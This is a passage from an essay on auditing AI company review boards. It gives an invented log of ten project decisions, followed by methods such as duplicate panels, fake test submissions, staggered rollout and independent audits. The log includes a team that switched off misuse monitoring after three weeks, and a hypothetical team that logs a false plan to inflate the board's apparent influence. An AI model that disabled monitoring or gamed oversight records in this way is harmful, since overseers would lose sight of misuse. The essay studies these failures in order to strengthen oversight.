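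| 4. Voice copier | Release with a consent check, which lawyers had demanded | Approve if it has a consent check | Released it as planned | None |
| 5. Internal agent | Let it change the company's code unsupervised | Refuse | Dropped the plan | Blocked |
| 6. Tool for screening job applicants | Sell it to a recruitment firm | Refuse | Sold it after executives overruled the board | None |
| 7. Paper on hacking tests | Publish in May | Approve with a paragraph on the tests' limits | Added the paragraph and published in May | Wording only |
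| 8. Image generator | Cancel because of its cost, which the board did not know | Refuse | Cancelled it | None |
| 9. Chatbot memory | Release without storing health details, which the first plan had included | Approve | Released it as planned | Deterred |
| 10. Low-cost model | Release without monitoring for misuse | Approve if there is monitoring | Released it with monitoring, then turned the monitoring off after three weeks | Reshaped for three weeks |

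This board changed fewer projects than its letters suggest. It refused three projects, held one and set conditions on four, but only one of the refusals stopped a project. Executives overruled the board on the screening tool, and the company was cancelling the image generator anyway. The voice copier already had its consent check.

The board changed five decisions (projects 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10). It approved the chatbot's memory without conditions, so its letters would show no effect there. The log shows that the team had removed the health details before the review, but not why. Someone had to ask the team, which in this example said it had expected the board to object.

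Five out of ten would be a poor estimate of the board's usual effect. If these were a random sample of real decisions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%. As with the two hypothetical research boards, the count also doesn't measure how much each decision mattered.

A team that wanted to make the board look influential could log a plan to release a model without monitoring, even though it had always meant to include monitoring. An auditor could check the logged plan against the budget. If engineers had been working on the monitoring for months, the entry would be false.

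### Running the other tests

For duplicate review, both panels must see the same version of the model and the same test results. Otherwise they may disagree only because the model has changed. If the board refuses 5% of projects, a random sample of 20 would contain one refusal on average, so the second panel should see all the refusals and a random sample of the rest. The company could then measure the panels' agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, after adjusting for the extra refusals in the sample.

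Members of a second panel may be careless, or unusually strict, if they know their verdict won't count. After both panels have voted, the company could draw lots to decide which verdict to follow. For its most dangerous models, it would be safer to follow the stricter verdict.

The test submissions would resemble GAO's fictitious surgical device. One might contain safety results from an earlier version of the model, and another might claim an outside approval that doesn't exist. The company should include sound submissions too, because a board that refused everything would also stop every faulty one. If the board stops eight of ten faulty submissions and only one of ten sound ones, it is telling them apart. A trusted person outside the board must know which submissions are fake, so that nobody acts on the board's decisions about them.

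Introducing review to teams in stages comes closest to the randomised trial that the advisory committee had in mind. Suppose a company has 12 product teams and no review board. It draws lots so that four teams start review in January, four in May and four in September. Between January and May, it can compare the four reviewed teams with eight unreviewed teams under the same executives and in the same market. If the reviewed teams plan stronger safeguards from the start, the board is probably influencing them before they submit anything.

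If a company reviews some products and not others as an experiment, the teams will talk to each other, which may make the effect of review look smaller than it is. The company also can't responsibly leave its most capable models unreviewed, and it releases too few of them for a useful comparison. It could run the experiment on lower-risk products, or keep the normal review for every model and introduce an extra step, such as outside testing, at different times.

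After launch, someone should check each condition at fixed dates and whenever the model changes. In the invented log, a check after a month would have shown that the monitoring was off. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that research needs ethical review afterwards as well as beforehand, partly because some researchers treat approval as a hurdle. Reviewing past decisions would also show a laboratory's board which of its approvals led to harm, something most IRBs rarely learn.

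The outside auditor should start from a list of everything the company released or put into internal use, then look for each item in the log. An auditor who started from the log would miss any model that staff had failed to submit, such as, reportedly, the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India. The auditor could also interview a few engineers about decisions that left no written record.

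A company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a drug company paying an IRB. A regulator could assign the auditor instead, or the company could pay for several years in advance through a trust. The auditor should publish how many projects the board blocked, delayed and changed, and how often executives overruled the board, even if the projects' names stay secret.
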